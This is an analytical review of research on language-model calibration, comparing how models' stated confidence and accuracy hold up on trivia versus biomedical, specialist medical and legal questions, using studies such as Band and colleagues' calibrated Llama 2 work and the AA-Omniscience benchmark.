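For long answers, the researchers had DeepSeek write five claims about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each claim. Sonnet then checked the claims against Wikipedia without seeing the confidence ratings, and labelled 20 of the 100 "contradicted". The researchers reviewed those 20 labels by hand and changed 15 of them to "supported" or "insufficient evidence".

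The review reverses the conclusion about DeepSeek's calibration. Excluding claims with insufficient evidence, DeepSeek's accuracy was 94% under the corrected labels, while the published counts imply it would have been between 77% and 80% under the original labels. Its average confidence in the claims that could be decided was about 91%, so the original labels would have made it look clearly overconfident when it was slightly underconfident.

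With the corrected labels, average confidence was 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones, and AUROC was 0.884. These results are encouraging, but they are based on five false claims, one of which had a confidence of at least 0.9. The researchers reviewed only the "contradicted" labels, so any false claims that Sonnet had marked as supported would still count as correct. Missing such errors was the main weakness of the checkers tested on MedExpert.

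## How much do accuracy and calibration fall from trivia to biomedical questions?

In 2024, Band and colleagues used the same test to evaluate models' paragraph-length answers to both trivia and biomedical questions. A simulated reader relying on paragraphs from their calibrated Llama 2 model answered about 65% of questions correctly on TriviaQA but 39% on BioASQ. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the reader's forecasts was roughly three times as high on BioASQ.

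### Calibration through a reader

A paragraph has no single confidence, and it may name several possible answers to the same question. Band and colleagues avoid both problems by scoring what a reader would conclude from the paragraph:

1. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, turns a question into a request for a paragraph on the same point, such as which gene is usually mutated in Tay-Sachs disease.
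2. The model being tested writes the paragraph.
3. A reader sees the original question and the paragraph, and gives a probability to each possible answer. The reader has to ignore anything they already know about the subject.
4. The reader's most probable answer counts as right or wrong, and its probability is the confidence. Accuracy and ECE follow from these in the usual way.

Under this definition, a model is calibrated if its paragraphs lead the reader to calibrated forecasts. ECE tests this only for the answer the reader thinks most likely. A stricter version applies to the whole forecast. For example, when the reader gives one answer 70% and another 30%, the second should be right 30% of the time.

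Calibration depends on how the reader interprets words like "likely" as well as on the model. If 60% of the claims a model calls "likely" are right, the text is calibrated for a reader who takes the word to mean 60% and overconfident for one who takes it to mean 80%.

The definition also ties calibration to decisions. Suppose a reader loses 1 point for a wrong answer and 0.3 for replying "I don't know". A reader who is 80% confident expects to lose 0.2 points by answering, and one who is 60% confident expects to lose 0.4, so answering is better only when confidence is above 70%. Band and colleagues use an earlier result from decision theory to show that, if the forecasts are calibrated, no other confidence threshold gives a lower average loss. The reader can also predict that loss, whereas an overconfident reader answers too often and loses more than expected.

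Most of the readers in the study were simulated with Claude 2, which listed the answers a paragraph offered in response to one request and gave each answer a probability in response to another. For TriviaQA, the researchers also recruited crowd workers, who read paragraphs from three models on 1,008 questions. With human readers, the calibrated model had an accuracy of 60.1% and an ECE of 0.116, close to the 64.7% and 0.108 with the simulated reader. The two kinds of reader agreed less on single paragraphs, where the correlation between their confidence was 0.63. The simulated reader is therefore a better guide to a model's average results than to how a person would interpret a particular paragraph.

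### Teaching Llama 2 to state its confidence

The researchers trained the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, in two steps. Both used questions from TriviaQA only.

The first step taught Llama 2 to report how consistent its answers were. For each request, Llama 2 wrote eight paragraphs, and Claude 2 merged them into one, with a confidence for each claim based on how often the claim appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs named the same book, the merged paragraph might give that book a confidence of 75%. The researchers then trained Llama 2 on about 10,000 of these merged paragraphs so that it could write one itself in a single attempt.

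In the second step, the model wrote new paragraphs and a smaller program acted as the reader. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that this reader gave to the correct answer. On average, this reward is highest when the reader's probabilities match the true chances. If one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has 30%, a forecast of 70% and 30% scores −0.61 on average, while a forecast of 90% and 10% scores −0.76.

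For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of Llama 2 with a reward only for naming the correct answer. This copy wrote the first Tay-Sachs paragraph, which has no hedges. The reward did not depend on the paragraph's wording, so hedging did not increase it.

### Results on four sets of questions

Band and colleagues tested the models on new questions from TriviaQA and on three datasets that they had not used in training. Jeopardy contains questions from the American quiz show. SciQ contains science exam questions written by crowd workers, from primary school to introductory college level. From BioASQ they took 1,515 factoid questions. The table gives accuracy followed by ECE, both measured with the simulated reader.

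| Model | TriviaQA | Jeopardy | SciQ | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, trained only to be right | 63.3% / 0.367 | 64.1% / 0.359 | 56.1% / 0.439 | 38.0% / 0.620 |
| Llama 2, after the first calibration step | 61.0% / 0.166 | 62.5% / 0.162 | 54.9% / 0.313 | 38.5% / 0.389 |
| Llama 2, after both steps | 64.7% / 0.108 | 65.7% / 0.088 | 56.9% / 0.213 | 38.9% / 0.342 |
| Eight Llama 2 paragraphs, merged by Claude 2 | 63.7% / 0.112 | 64.5% / 0.104 | 57.9% / 0.295 | 40.4% / 0.374 |
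| GPT-4, without examples | 78.0% / 0.220 | 77.6% / 0.224 | 66.2% / 0.338 | 62.1% / 0.379 |
| GPT-4, asked to state probabilities | 77.7% / 0.212 | 78.0% / 0.207 | 68.5% / 0.304 | 62.3% / 0.356 |
| GPT-4, shown eight paragraphs with confidence | 80.4% / 0.119 | 80.3% / 0.130 | 70.5% / 0.225 | 61.4% / 0.281 |

From TriviaQA to BioASQ, accuracy fell by 26 points for the calibrated Llama 2 model and by 16 points for GPT-4 without examples. But the error rate grew by a factor of about 1.7 for both models, from 35% to 61% for Llama 2 and from 22% to 38% for GPT-4.

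Synonyms missing from the reference answers probably explain little of this fall, because a language model checked whether the reader's answer matched the reference in meaning, rather than BioASQ's own scoring program. But the researchers used Claude 3 Opus for SciQ and BioASQ and the older Claude 2 for the two quiz sets, so part of the fall could come from a difference in strictness between the two models.

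Calibration training helped on biomedical questions, though less than on trivia. Compared with the version trained only to answer correctly, the calibrated model's ECE was 71% lower on TriviaQA and 45% lower on BioASQ. Its accuracy was about the same or slightly higher on all four datasets.

### Did the model become less confident?

ECE can rise because a model becomes more confident or because it becomes less accurate without becoming less confident. The averages in the published table suggest that the second happened here, but Band and colleagues do not report this result.

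GPT-4 without examples has to be left out of the calibration comparison because its ECE doesn't measure its confidence. The researchers set confidence to 1 for every answer from a model that had not been asked or trained to express it. ECE then equals one minus accuracy, which is 0.220 at 78.0% accuracy and 0.379 at 62.1%. GPT-4's ECE therefore rose only because its accuracy fell, and any hedges it added unprompted did not affect the result.

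The calibrated Llama 2 model's average confidence is at most its accuracy plus its ECE. ECE adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy in all the bins without letting any cancel out, so the difference between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than ECE.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.647 | 0.108 | 0.755 |
| Jeopardy | 0.657 | 0.088 | 0.745 |
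| SciQ | 0.569 | 0.213 | 0.782 |
| BioASQ | 0.389 | 0.342 | 0.731 |
| Biographies | 0.468 | 0.266 | 0.734 |

The last row comes from a separate test in which the models wrote biographies of 500 people and the researchers checked every claim with a version of FActScore.

If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, the last column gives its average confidence, which fell by only about two points from TriviaQA to BioASQ while accuracy fell by 26 points. A reader of the BioASQ paragraphs would then have expected to be wrong about 27% of the time, but would have been wrong 61% of the time.

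The true average confidence could be lower. If a tenth of the BioASQ gap came from underconfidence, for example, it would be 0.66 instead of 0.73. The scoring also raises the averages slightly because it counts a paragraph that offers no answer as wrong with a confidence of 1, though such paragraphs are reportedly rare.

The published paragraphs fit the idea that confidence hardly changed. There are eight, two picked at random from each question set, and in five of them the calibrated model gave a percentage for its main answer: 75% on one TriviaQA question, 50% on one Jeopardy question, 70% on one SciQ question, and 70% on both BioASQ questions. This sample is far too small to prove anything, but it shows no sign that the model was more cautious about biomedicine.

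Band and colleagues describe the model's BioASQ forecasts as covering a variety of confidence levels, so it did not give every answer the same confidence. ECE alone can't show whether that variety was useful.

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern. With eight example paragraphs to imitate, its average confidence was at most 0.92 on TriviaQA and 0.90 on BioASQ, although its accuracy was 19 points lower on BioASQ. Simply asking GPT-4 to state probabilities barely improved its calibration, giving an ECE of 0.356 on BioASQ, compared with 0.377 for complete certainty.

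### Unfamiliar questions are not enough to explain it

The calibrated model had trained on TriviaQA but not on Jeopardy or BioASQ, yet its ECE on Jeopardy was 0.088, slightly better than on TriviaQA. This is evidence that its stated confidence did not fail on BioASQ only because the questions came from a different source. But Jeopardy also tests general knowledge, so the result doesn't show that the model could handle a new subject.

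The row for merged paragraphs is more informative about the role of training. There, Llama 2 wrote eight paragraphs for each test question and Claude 2 merged them, so the confidence came from counting answers. Nobody had trained Llama 2 to express confidence, although its instructions included eight example paragraphs on TriviaQA topics. ECE still rose from 0.112 to 0.374, about as much as for the trained model.

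Agreement between the eight paragraphs was itself a worse guide to the truth on biomedical questions than on trivia. It therefore seems unlikely that the main problem was a habit of hedging that failed to carry over from trivia. If the whole gap was overconfidence, average confidence in the merged paragraphs was 0.75 on TriviaQA and 0.78 on BioASQ. Llama 2's paragraphs would then have agreed with each other about as often on biomedical questions, even though they were wrong much more often. Claude 2 may have contributed to this by leaving out answers that appeared only once or twice.

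The results on SciQ and the biographies also make a purely biomedical explanation less likely. On SciQ, which covers school physics and chemistry as well as biology, ECE was twice as high as on TriviaQA. SciQ's questions were originally multiple-choice, however, and some may have no single right answer without their options. The biographies are not about science, but their ECE of 0.266 was well above the result for trivia. On both, accuracy was lower than on TriviaQA, while the limit on average confidence stayed near 0.75.

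### A wrong answer with 70% confidence

One of the two BioASQ examples is a question about which type of GTPase a cell needs in order to activate mTORC1 in response to amino acids. GTPases are enzymes that work as switches inside cells, and mTORC1 is a group of proteins that controls cell growth. The reference answer is "heterodimeric Rag GTPases".

The calibrated model gave a 70% likelihood to mTORC1, 20% to the GTPase Rheb, and 10% to Rag GTPases. The 70% answer makes little sense, because the question asks what activates mTORC1, and mTORC1 is not a GTPase. In the next sentence, the model wrote that it believed amino acids bind to Rag GTPases, which then activate mTORC1. The right answer, Rag GTPases, therefore appeared twice, first with a 10% probability and then in an explanation that contradicts the 70% answer.

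The simulated reader relies mainly on the stated percentages, so this paragraph should count as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.7. A biologist who noticed the contradiction would probably trust the paragraph less and might choose the right answer, but readers in the test are supposed to set their own knowledge aside.

The version trained only to be right did no better. It answered "rapamycin-sensitive GTPases" without a hedge and explained how they work. Under the reward from the second training step, giving the right answer a probability of 10% earns −2.3, while leaving it out earns −9.2, the lowest reward the researchers allowed. A reader of the calibrated paragraph at least learns that Rag GTPases are a possibility.

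In the Tay-Sachs paragraph, the model also gave 70% to its main answer, HEXA, which was correct. Across BioASQ, the average gap is 0.34, so probably well below 70% of the answers given 70% are correct.

### What the test leaves out

The test grades only one fact in each BioASQ paragraph, so when the calibrated model named the wrong enzyme for GAA in its Tay-Sachs paragraph, the error did not affect the result. The study measured calibration claim by claim only for the biographies, so it doesn't show how well the model's confidence matched the accuracy of its other biomedical claims.

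Only simulated readers read the BioASQ paragraphs. Human and simulated readers gave similar averages on trivia, but technical paragraphs may be harder to interpret, especially when they contain contradictions.

The published margins of error for BioASQ also understate the uncertainty. The calibrated model's accuracy has a 95% interval from 38.4% to 39.4%, but this reflects only the variation across ten runs on the same 1,515 questions. With a different set of 1,515 similar questions, accuracy could easily differ by 2.5 points in either direction. GPT-4 had only one run on BioASQ. These uncertainties are far too small to explain a fall of 16 or 26 points.

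The age of the models matters more. Llama 2 and this version of GPT-4 both date from 2023. Newer models know far more biomedicine, so the exact figures should not be applied to them.

### Newer comparisons of the same two question sets

Studies from 2026 have again compared TriviaQA and BioASQ, but mostly by AUROC, which does not measure calibration. AUROC is not consistently lower on the biomedical questions.

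In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) tested four open models, including two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The measures they compared include SINdex and SAPLMA. SINdex, which is related to semantic entropy, calculates how much ten answers to the same question differ in meaning. SAPLMA is a small program trained on marked answers to use the model's internal activity to detect errors. The table gives the measures' AUROC.

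| Model | SINdex: TriviaQA | SINdex: BioASQ | SAPLMA: TriviaQA | SAPLMA: BioASQ | SAPLMA: BioASQ, after training on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.802 | 0.729 | 0.833 | 0.757 | 0.592 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.689 | 0.792 | 0.843 | 0.792 | 0.568 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.657 | 0.805 | 0.855 | 0.817 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.683 | 0.814 | 0.867 | 0.832 | 0.636 |

SINdex, which needs no training, worked better on BioASQ than on TriviaQA for three of the four models. Semantic entropy also had a higher AUROC on BioASQ (see the previous section). SAPLMA did slightly worse on BioASQ when trained on BioASQ questions.

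The last column shows a much larger loss from domain shift. When SAPLMA was trained on TriviaQA and two other general sets, its AUROC on BioASQ was between 0.55 and 0.64, not far above chance. When it was trained on BioASQ, it reached 0.76 to 0.83, so the models' internal activity contains signs of biomedical errors. After training on the general sets, SAPLMA relied on signs specific to general questions.

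Yao and colleagues reduced this loss with a correction to the model's internal representations. A model represents a question and its answer as long lists of numbers, which can be treated as directions. The researchers remove the part of the answer's representation that points in the same direction as the question's, which they think mostly reflects the subject. What remains is less tied to any one field. With this correction, a detector trained on general questions had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.78 on BioASQ, within about 0.025 of the same detector trained on BioASQ. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so outside researchers can't use it on closed models.

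In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) developed a method that does work for closed models. They train a small Llama 3 model to imitate the larger model's answers. They then run the small model on an answer from the larger one and use the scores it gives to possible next tokens to estimate how doubtful that answer is. The study used short answers to 800 questions from each set.

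This method's AUROC was about the same on both sets for GPT-4 (0.69 on TriviaQA and 0.70 on BioASQ). It was higher on BioASQ for Llama 2 70B (0.65 and 0.70) and lower for Qwen3-32B (0.69 and 0.66). These differences are small compared with the reported uncertainty, which is often two to four points. Semantic entropy's results also varied by model, with better performance on TriviaQA for Llama 2 70B and on BioASQ for GPT-4.

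Cui and colleagues do not report accuracy, but they do report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Like AUROC, AUPR rewards higher confidence in right answers, but it also tends to rise when a larger share of the answers is right. For GPT-4, a measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.66 on both TriviaQA and BioASQ, but its AUPR was 0.95 on TriviaQA and 0.87 on BioASQ. This suggests that GPT-4 got a smaller share of the biomedical questions right, as it did in 2024.

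For Qwen3-32B, a similar measure had an AUROC of 0.64 on both sets and a higher AUPR on BioASQ (0.83 against 0.79), so this newer model may have been at least as accurate on biomedicine as on trivia. The evidence is indirect, because AUPR also depends on how confidence is distributed among the answers. If the result is real, it could mean that the model is weak at trivia rather than strong in biomedicine.

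### Why good ranking does not rule out poor calibration

Neither of these studies measured ECE on BioASQ, so they can't show whether newer models are still overconfident there. A model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones equally well on trivia and biomedical questions and still be far too high on one of them.

Suppose a model gives each answer a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.5. It gives 0.9 to 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. These shares are the same for trivia and biomedicine, but the model gets 75 of 100 trivia questions right and only 40 of 100 biomedical ones.

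| | Trivia | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 40% |
| Accuracy of answers with 0.9 confidence | 86% | 57% |
| Accuracy of answers with 0.5 confidence | 50% | 18% |
| Average confidence | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0.03 | 0.32 |

AUROC is identical because it compares right answers with wrong ones and does not depend on how many there are of each. ECE is about ten times higher in biomedicine because the same confidence goes with much lower accuracy. The invented figures resemble Band and colleagues' results, where accuracy fell steeply and average confidence probably fell very little. The newer AUROC results are therefore compatible with their finding.

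Newer models are not necessarily well calibrated on trivia either. Just asking a model to state its confidence as a number is still unreliable, judging by *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025). Its method also has the model rate alternative answers that it made up itself, and lowers the model's confidence if it finds several of them believable. On TriviaQA, this reduced ECE by an average of 0.196 compared with the stated confidence, which must therefore have had an average ECE of at least 0.196. That is nearly twice the ECE of the Llama 2 model that Band and colleagues had trained on the same kind of question.

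## Does calibration fail because of the subject or because of the difficulty?

Band and colleagues' Llama 2 model was probably about as confident on BioASQ as on trivia, but it was right far less often. The BioASQ questions were on a different subject and were also harder for the model, so the study can't show which difference mattered. Researchers can separate the two by varying difficulty within one subject, or by comparing subjects at a similar difficulty.

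### Five possible causes

| Possible cause | How it would make confidence misleading | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| The subject itself | The model can judge its own knowledge in some fields but not in others | Confidence fails on easy medical questions too |
| Rare facts | The model has seldom or never seen the fact and fills the gap with something plausible | Obscure facts cause trouble in every field, and supplying the right document helps |
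| Harder reasoning | The model knows the facts but combines them wrongly | Hard physics causes as much trouble as medicine, and documents help little |
| Unfamiliar question style | Confidence reflects the kinds of question the model trained on | Rewording the questions, or training on the new style, fixes the problem |
| Disputed or outdated answers | The reference answer is wrong, or experts disagree about it | The problem shrinks when experts mark the answers again |

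These causes can act together. A question about a rare drug interaction may depend on a fact that appears in only two papers, require several steps of reasoning, and have an answer that changed last year. Llama 2 was well calibrated on Jeopardy, which was also new to it, and this is evidence against question style as the main cause.

### Varying the difficulty within medicine

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system can save effort by searching for documents only when the model seems unsure. Qwen2.5-32B, an open Alibaba model from 2024, answered 500 multiple-choice questions from each of three medical sets, then answered each question again with five retrieved documents. The researchers measured the model's confidence as the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely options.

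| | Licensing exam (MedQA) | Health and biology (MMLU-Pro) | Specialist questions (MedXpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options per question | 4 | 3 to 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 72.2% | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Accuracy with documents | 74.6% | 79.4% | 26.0% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.781 | 0.891 | 0.506 |

Medicine alone can't explain the failure, because the same model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well on two of the three medical sets. On the specialist questions, it did so no better than chance.

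Other measures of confidence did no better. On 200 of the specialist questions, three measures based on the option probabilities and the model's own rating from 1 to 5 all had an AUROC of about 0.39, while answer consistency over five samples had an AUROC of 0.52. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

She and her colleagues then tried to repair the scores. They count five corrections, but one is the uncorrected score. Two more could not have helped much. Reversing the scores only turns an AUROC of 0.506 into 0.494, and stretching them without changing their order cannot change AUROC. Another correction relied more on the model's confidence when a question resembled the licensing questions. It reached 0.503, because all the specialist questions looked about equally unfamiliar. Combining it with the stretched scores gave 0.507. This is therefore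 weaker evidence than five failed corrections would be, although it does show that two reasonable ideas did not help.

The best policy for the system She and colleagues envisaged was to search on every specialist question. Documents helped most on questions where the model's confidence did not indicate that it needed them.

### How strong is the specialist result?

She et al. call AUROC a measure of calibration, but it measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The study shows that Qwen2.5-32B's confidence did not separate them on the specialist questions. It can't show whether the model was overconfident, because it reports neither ECE nor the Brier score.

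The low accuracy also limits how well any confidence measure could have performed. Suppose the model could answer about 5% of the questions without guessing and chose at random among ten options for the rest. It would get about 15% right, and nearly two-thirds of those right answers would be lucky guesses. Even a measure that identified every guess would have an AUROC no higher than about 0.68, because it could not separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. For the licensing questions, with four options and 72% accuracy, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.94.

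Some of the fall from 0.78 to 0.51 could therefore come from guessing. But 0.51 is also well below 0.68, so guessing is unlikely to explain all of it. With only 74 right answers to rank, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.43 to 0.58, but it excludes anything close to the licensing result.

The published figures are not entirely consistent. The AUROC of the same measure on the specialist questions is 0.506 in one table, 0.45 in another and 0.39 in the sample of 200. The counts of answers that changed with documents also do not match the reported gains in accuracy. The conclusion still holds because all three AUROC values are at or below chance, allowing for sampling error, but their second decimal place is not very informative.

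The three sets differ in more than difficulty. The specialist questions always have ten options, which gives the model more plausible wrong answers to choose from. But the health and biology questions have up to ten, and the model's confidence worked best on those, so a long list of options is not enough to cause the failure. Question style is also unlikely to explain it, since all three sets use multiple-choice exam-style questions.

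The documents raised accuracy on the specialist questions by 11 points, which suggests that the model had been missing some facts. They came from the training part of MedQA, which is exam material and not specialist literature, and better documents might have helped more. Even with the documents, the model got 74% of the questions wrong, and the study can't show how many of those errors came from faulty reasoning.

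### Why asking again does not always help

Answer consistency can't detect an error that the model makes every time. The table shows why, using three invented questions with five samples each.

| The model's state | Main answer | Five samples | Right answer | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the answer | B | B, B, B, B, B | B | 1.0 |
| It is guessing | B | B, D, A, B, G | F | 0.4 |
| It has learned something false | C | C, C, C, C, C | E | 1.0 |

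Checking consistency across samples identifies the guess but gives the false belief the same score as real knowledge. Taking 100 samples instead of five would give a more precise estimate of how often the model picks C, but no more information about whether C is right.

Multiple-choice questions may make this worse. Exam writers try to include wrong options that attract people with partial knowledge, and a model with partial knowledge may choose the same wrong option every time. In free text, its wrong answers might vary more.

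She and her colleagues explain the consistency result by describing the model as consistently wrong. Their AUROC of 0.52 fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because AUROC would also have been near 0.5 if the model's samples had varied widely on every question, whether its main answer was right or wrong. Checking how often the samples agreed on the questions the model got wrong would distinguish the two explanations. With about 30 right answers in the sample of 200, the true AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.41 to 0.63, so consistency may have been slightly informative.

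Müller and colleagues, by contrast, found answer consistency well calibrated on science and mathematics questions. Several differences could reconcile the results:

- **The kind of error.** A model that works through a physics problem can slip at many different steps, so its wrong attempts often end in different answers. A model that has learned the wrong side effect for a drug will probably recall the same one each time.
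- **Reasoning before the answer.** Müller and colleagues sampled long responses. She and colleagues took the model's probabilities at the first token of its answer, which leaves no room for reasoning first, and they seem to have sampled short answers too.
- **The measure.** Consistency can match average accuracy at each level and still rank the answers to a very hard set of questions poorly.

If the kind of error is the main reason, "difficulty" covers two separate problems. Repeated sampling would help catch errors on questions that are hard because they need many steps, but not on those that are hard because the model has learned a falsehood. It may or may not catch errors about rare facts. Sampling showed that DeepSeek-V3 was guessing Kalai's birthday, but a model that confuses a rare disease with a common one may make the same mistake in every sample.

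### Newer models on the same questions

She and colleagues repeated the test with five large models from Chinese developers, using 200 questions from each set. They could not get the option probabilities for these models, so they asked the models to state their confidence. The table gives accuracy followed by AUROC.

| Model | Licensing exam | Health and biology | Specialist questions |
|---|---|---|---|
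| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% / 0.869 | 93.5% / 0.649 | 57.5% / 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% / 0.842 | 93.0% / 0.627 | 45.0% / 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% / 0.815 | 88.0% / 0.674 | 31.0% / 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% / 0.542 | 90.0% / 0.485 | 41.0% / 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% / 0.461 | 92.0% / 0.529 | 30.5% / 0.493 |

The best evidence in the study comes from Qwen3.7-Plus, which got 57.5% of the specialist questions right, far above the 10% expected from guessing. This left plenty of right and wrong answers to compare, and lucky guesses would hardly have lowered its best possible AUROC. Yet its AUROC was 0.61 on the specialist questions, compared with 0.87 on the licensing exam. The low accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B therefore can't be the only reason for the poor result on the specialist questions.

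The researchers conclude that the pattern holds for all five models, but only three show a clear fall from good to poor. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones even on the licensing exam. DeepSeek's AUROC of 0.54 on that exam is based on just eight wrong answers, and the true value could be as low as 0.35 or as high as 0.75. Both models may also have given nearly every answer the top rating, which would pull AUROC towards 0.5 because the scores would be tied. Dai and Wang found that the confidence scores of other recent models cluster on a few values.

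The middle column is harder to explain by difficulty. Qwen3.7-Plus was almost as accurate on health and biology as on the licensing exam, but its AUROC was 0.22 lower. On the specialist questions, its accuracy fell by another 36 points, while its AUROC fell by only another 0.04. GLM-5.1 shows the same pattern, as does MiniMax-M2.5 to a lesser extent. If difficulty were the main cause, we would expect AUROC to fall most where accuracy dropped.

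Faulty reference answers could be part of the reason. Qwen3.7-Plus got only 13 of the health and biology questions wrong. If the model was actually right in half of those cases, and was as confident in them as in its other right answers, a measure with an AUROC of 0.87 for real errors would appear to have one of about 0.69. Nobody has shown that so many of these references are faulty. But as models improve, faulty references make up a growing share of their apparent errors, so tests of confidence on easier questions become less trustworthy. With only 13 errors, the fall could also be partly chance.

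Size did not explain which models could judge their own answers. MiniMax-M2.5, with 229 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.82 on the licensing exam, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, had 0.54. Within the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, larger models had been much better at rating their own claims, so differences in training between developers may matter more than size.

### Comparing six fields

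*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) varied the subject instead. The test, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tried them on models from several developers to select a set that was difficult enough. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as a name or a date, and the models answer from memory.

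The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The test has two main measures besides accuracy:

- Score = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect answers / all questions that the model did not get right

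A partly correct answer or an admission of ignorance leaves the score unchanged. A model with 60% confidence in an answer can expect to gain 0.2 points by giving it, because it has a 60% chance of winning a point and a 40% chance of losing one. At 40% confidence, it can expect to lose 0.2 points, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. The score tests whether a model can apply something like this threshold, but it doesn't measure calibration at other levels. A model could get a high score while treating answers that are 60% likely to be correct the same as answers that are 99% likely.

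When Jackson and colleagues published the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest overall score, 4.8, and led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, also from xAI, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

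These rankings suggest that subject has some effect of its own. If only general difficulty mattered, the same models should do best in every field. But the results by field compare models only with one another, so they do not show whether law is harder than health. The researchers also removed easy questions, which may have hidden differences between the fields. And a model may lead in a field because it knows more, because it declines to answer more often when it should, or both.

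The test can't compare rare facts with hard reasoning, because it asks only for facts. HLE-Diamond is better suited to this comparison, because 500 of its questions test knowledge and 500 test reasoning. It is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Models give a confidence score with every answer, so researchers could calculate calibration for each half, but Artificial Analysis reports only accuracy.

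### Legal facts

The legal questions show how rare a specialist fact can be. One asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, which the Arkansas Supreme Court decided in 1963. The answer is Faulkner County. The sample wrong answer is Polk County, also in Arkansas, and a lawyer who didn't know the case would have no reason to doubt it. Few documents apart from the judgment are likely to mention the farm, so this is the kind of fact on which Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts errors.

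Law also depends on exact references. Jackson and colleagues generally avoided questions about what a particular source says, but made an exception for law, where experts need to know specific sections and provisions. A section number has to match exactly to count as correct, so a model could state a rule correctly and still lose a point for citing an adjacent section, which is an error of recall rather than legal reasoning.

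Disputed answers should matter less in this test than in legal practice. One early question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage, the rule that limits compensation to losses closely enough connected to a breach of contract. Many cases have addressed it, so the revised question specifies a 2020 case from the Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from several Commonwealth countries. Such revisions make marking fairer, but they remove the questions on which lawyers disagree, where a reader would most need a model to express doubt.

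Very recent facts can't explain many of the errors. Across all six fields, fewer than 2% of the questions with a clear date have answers that first became public in 2025. A model could still have learned an outdated version of a law, because its training text may include both the old wording and the new.

These are all short answers. For longer legal work, Artificial Analysis runs a test called Harvey LAB-AA, in which models prepare documents for 120 legal tasks. Three language models judge each document against a list of criteria, and a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. This standard is much stricter than factual precision. But the test scores only the documents, so it can't show whether a model assigned lower confidence to its doubtful claims.

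### Knowing more or guessing less?

The best AA-Omniscience score has risen from 4.8 to 67 in about a year. Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79%. Subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, about 12%. The model therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the 21% of questions it did not get right (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding).

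This arithmetic also works for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The model therefore answered 23.8% of all questions wrongly, which implies a score of 43.4. The company describes this score as level with that of Claude Fable 5, whose accuracy of 65.4% and hallucination rate of 63.6% also give 43.4. The table compares these models with others. The shares of wrong answers, the scores for GPT-5 and the two older Fable models, and the hallucination rate for Fable 5.2 are calculated from the published figures.

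| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22% | 43 | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 24% | 43 | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (newer questions) | 79% | 12% | 67 | about 57% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because Artificial Analysis changed the test in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. The new set has 3,000 questions, and a different model marks the answers. Most models score lower on it, so the change probably did not inflate the rise. On the original questions, which allow a fairer comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 43 in September 2026, compared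 with the top score of 4.8 in November 2025.

Full answers from Claude Fable 5.2 were right about 87% of the time, compared with about 54% for Claude 4.1 Opus, which is a large improvement for readers. But most of this gain seems to come from Fable 5.2 knowing more. When Claude 4.1 Opus could not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 48% of the time, and the three Fable models did so more often. Artificial Analysis also attributes Fable 5's lead in June 2026 to its accuracy rather than to a low hallucination rate. Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in Fable 5's place, so Fable 5's figures do not describe that model alone.

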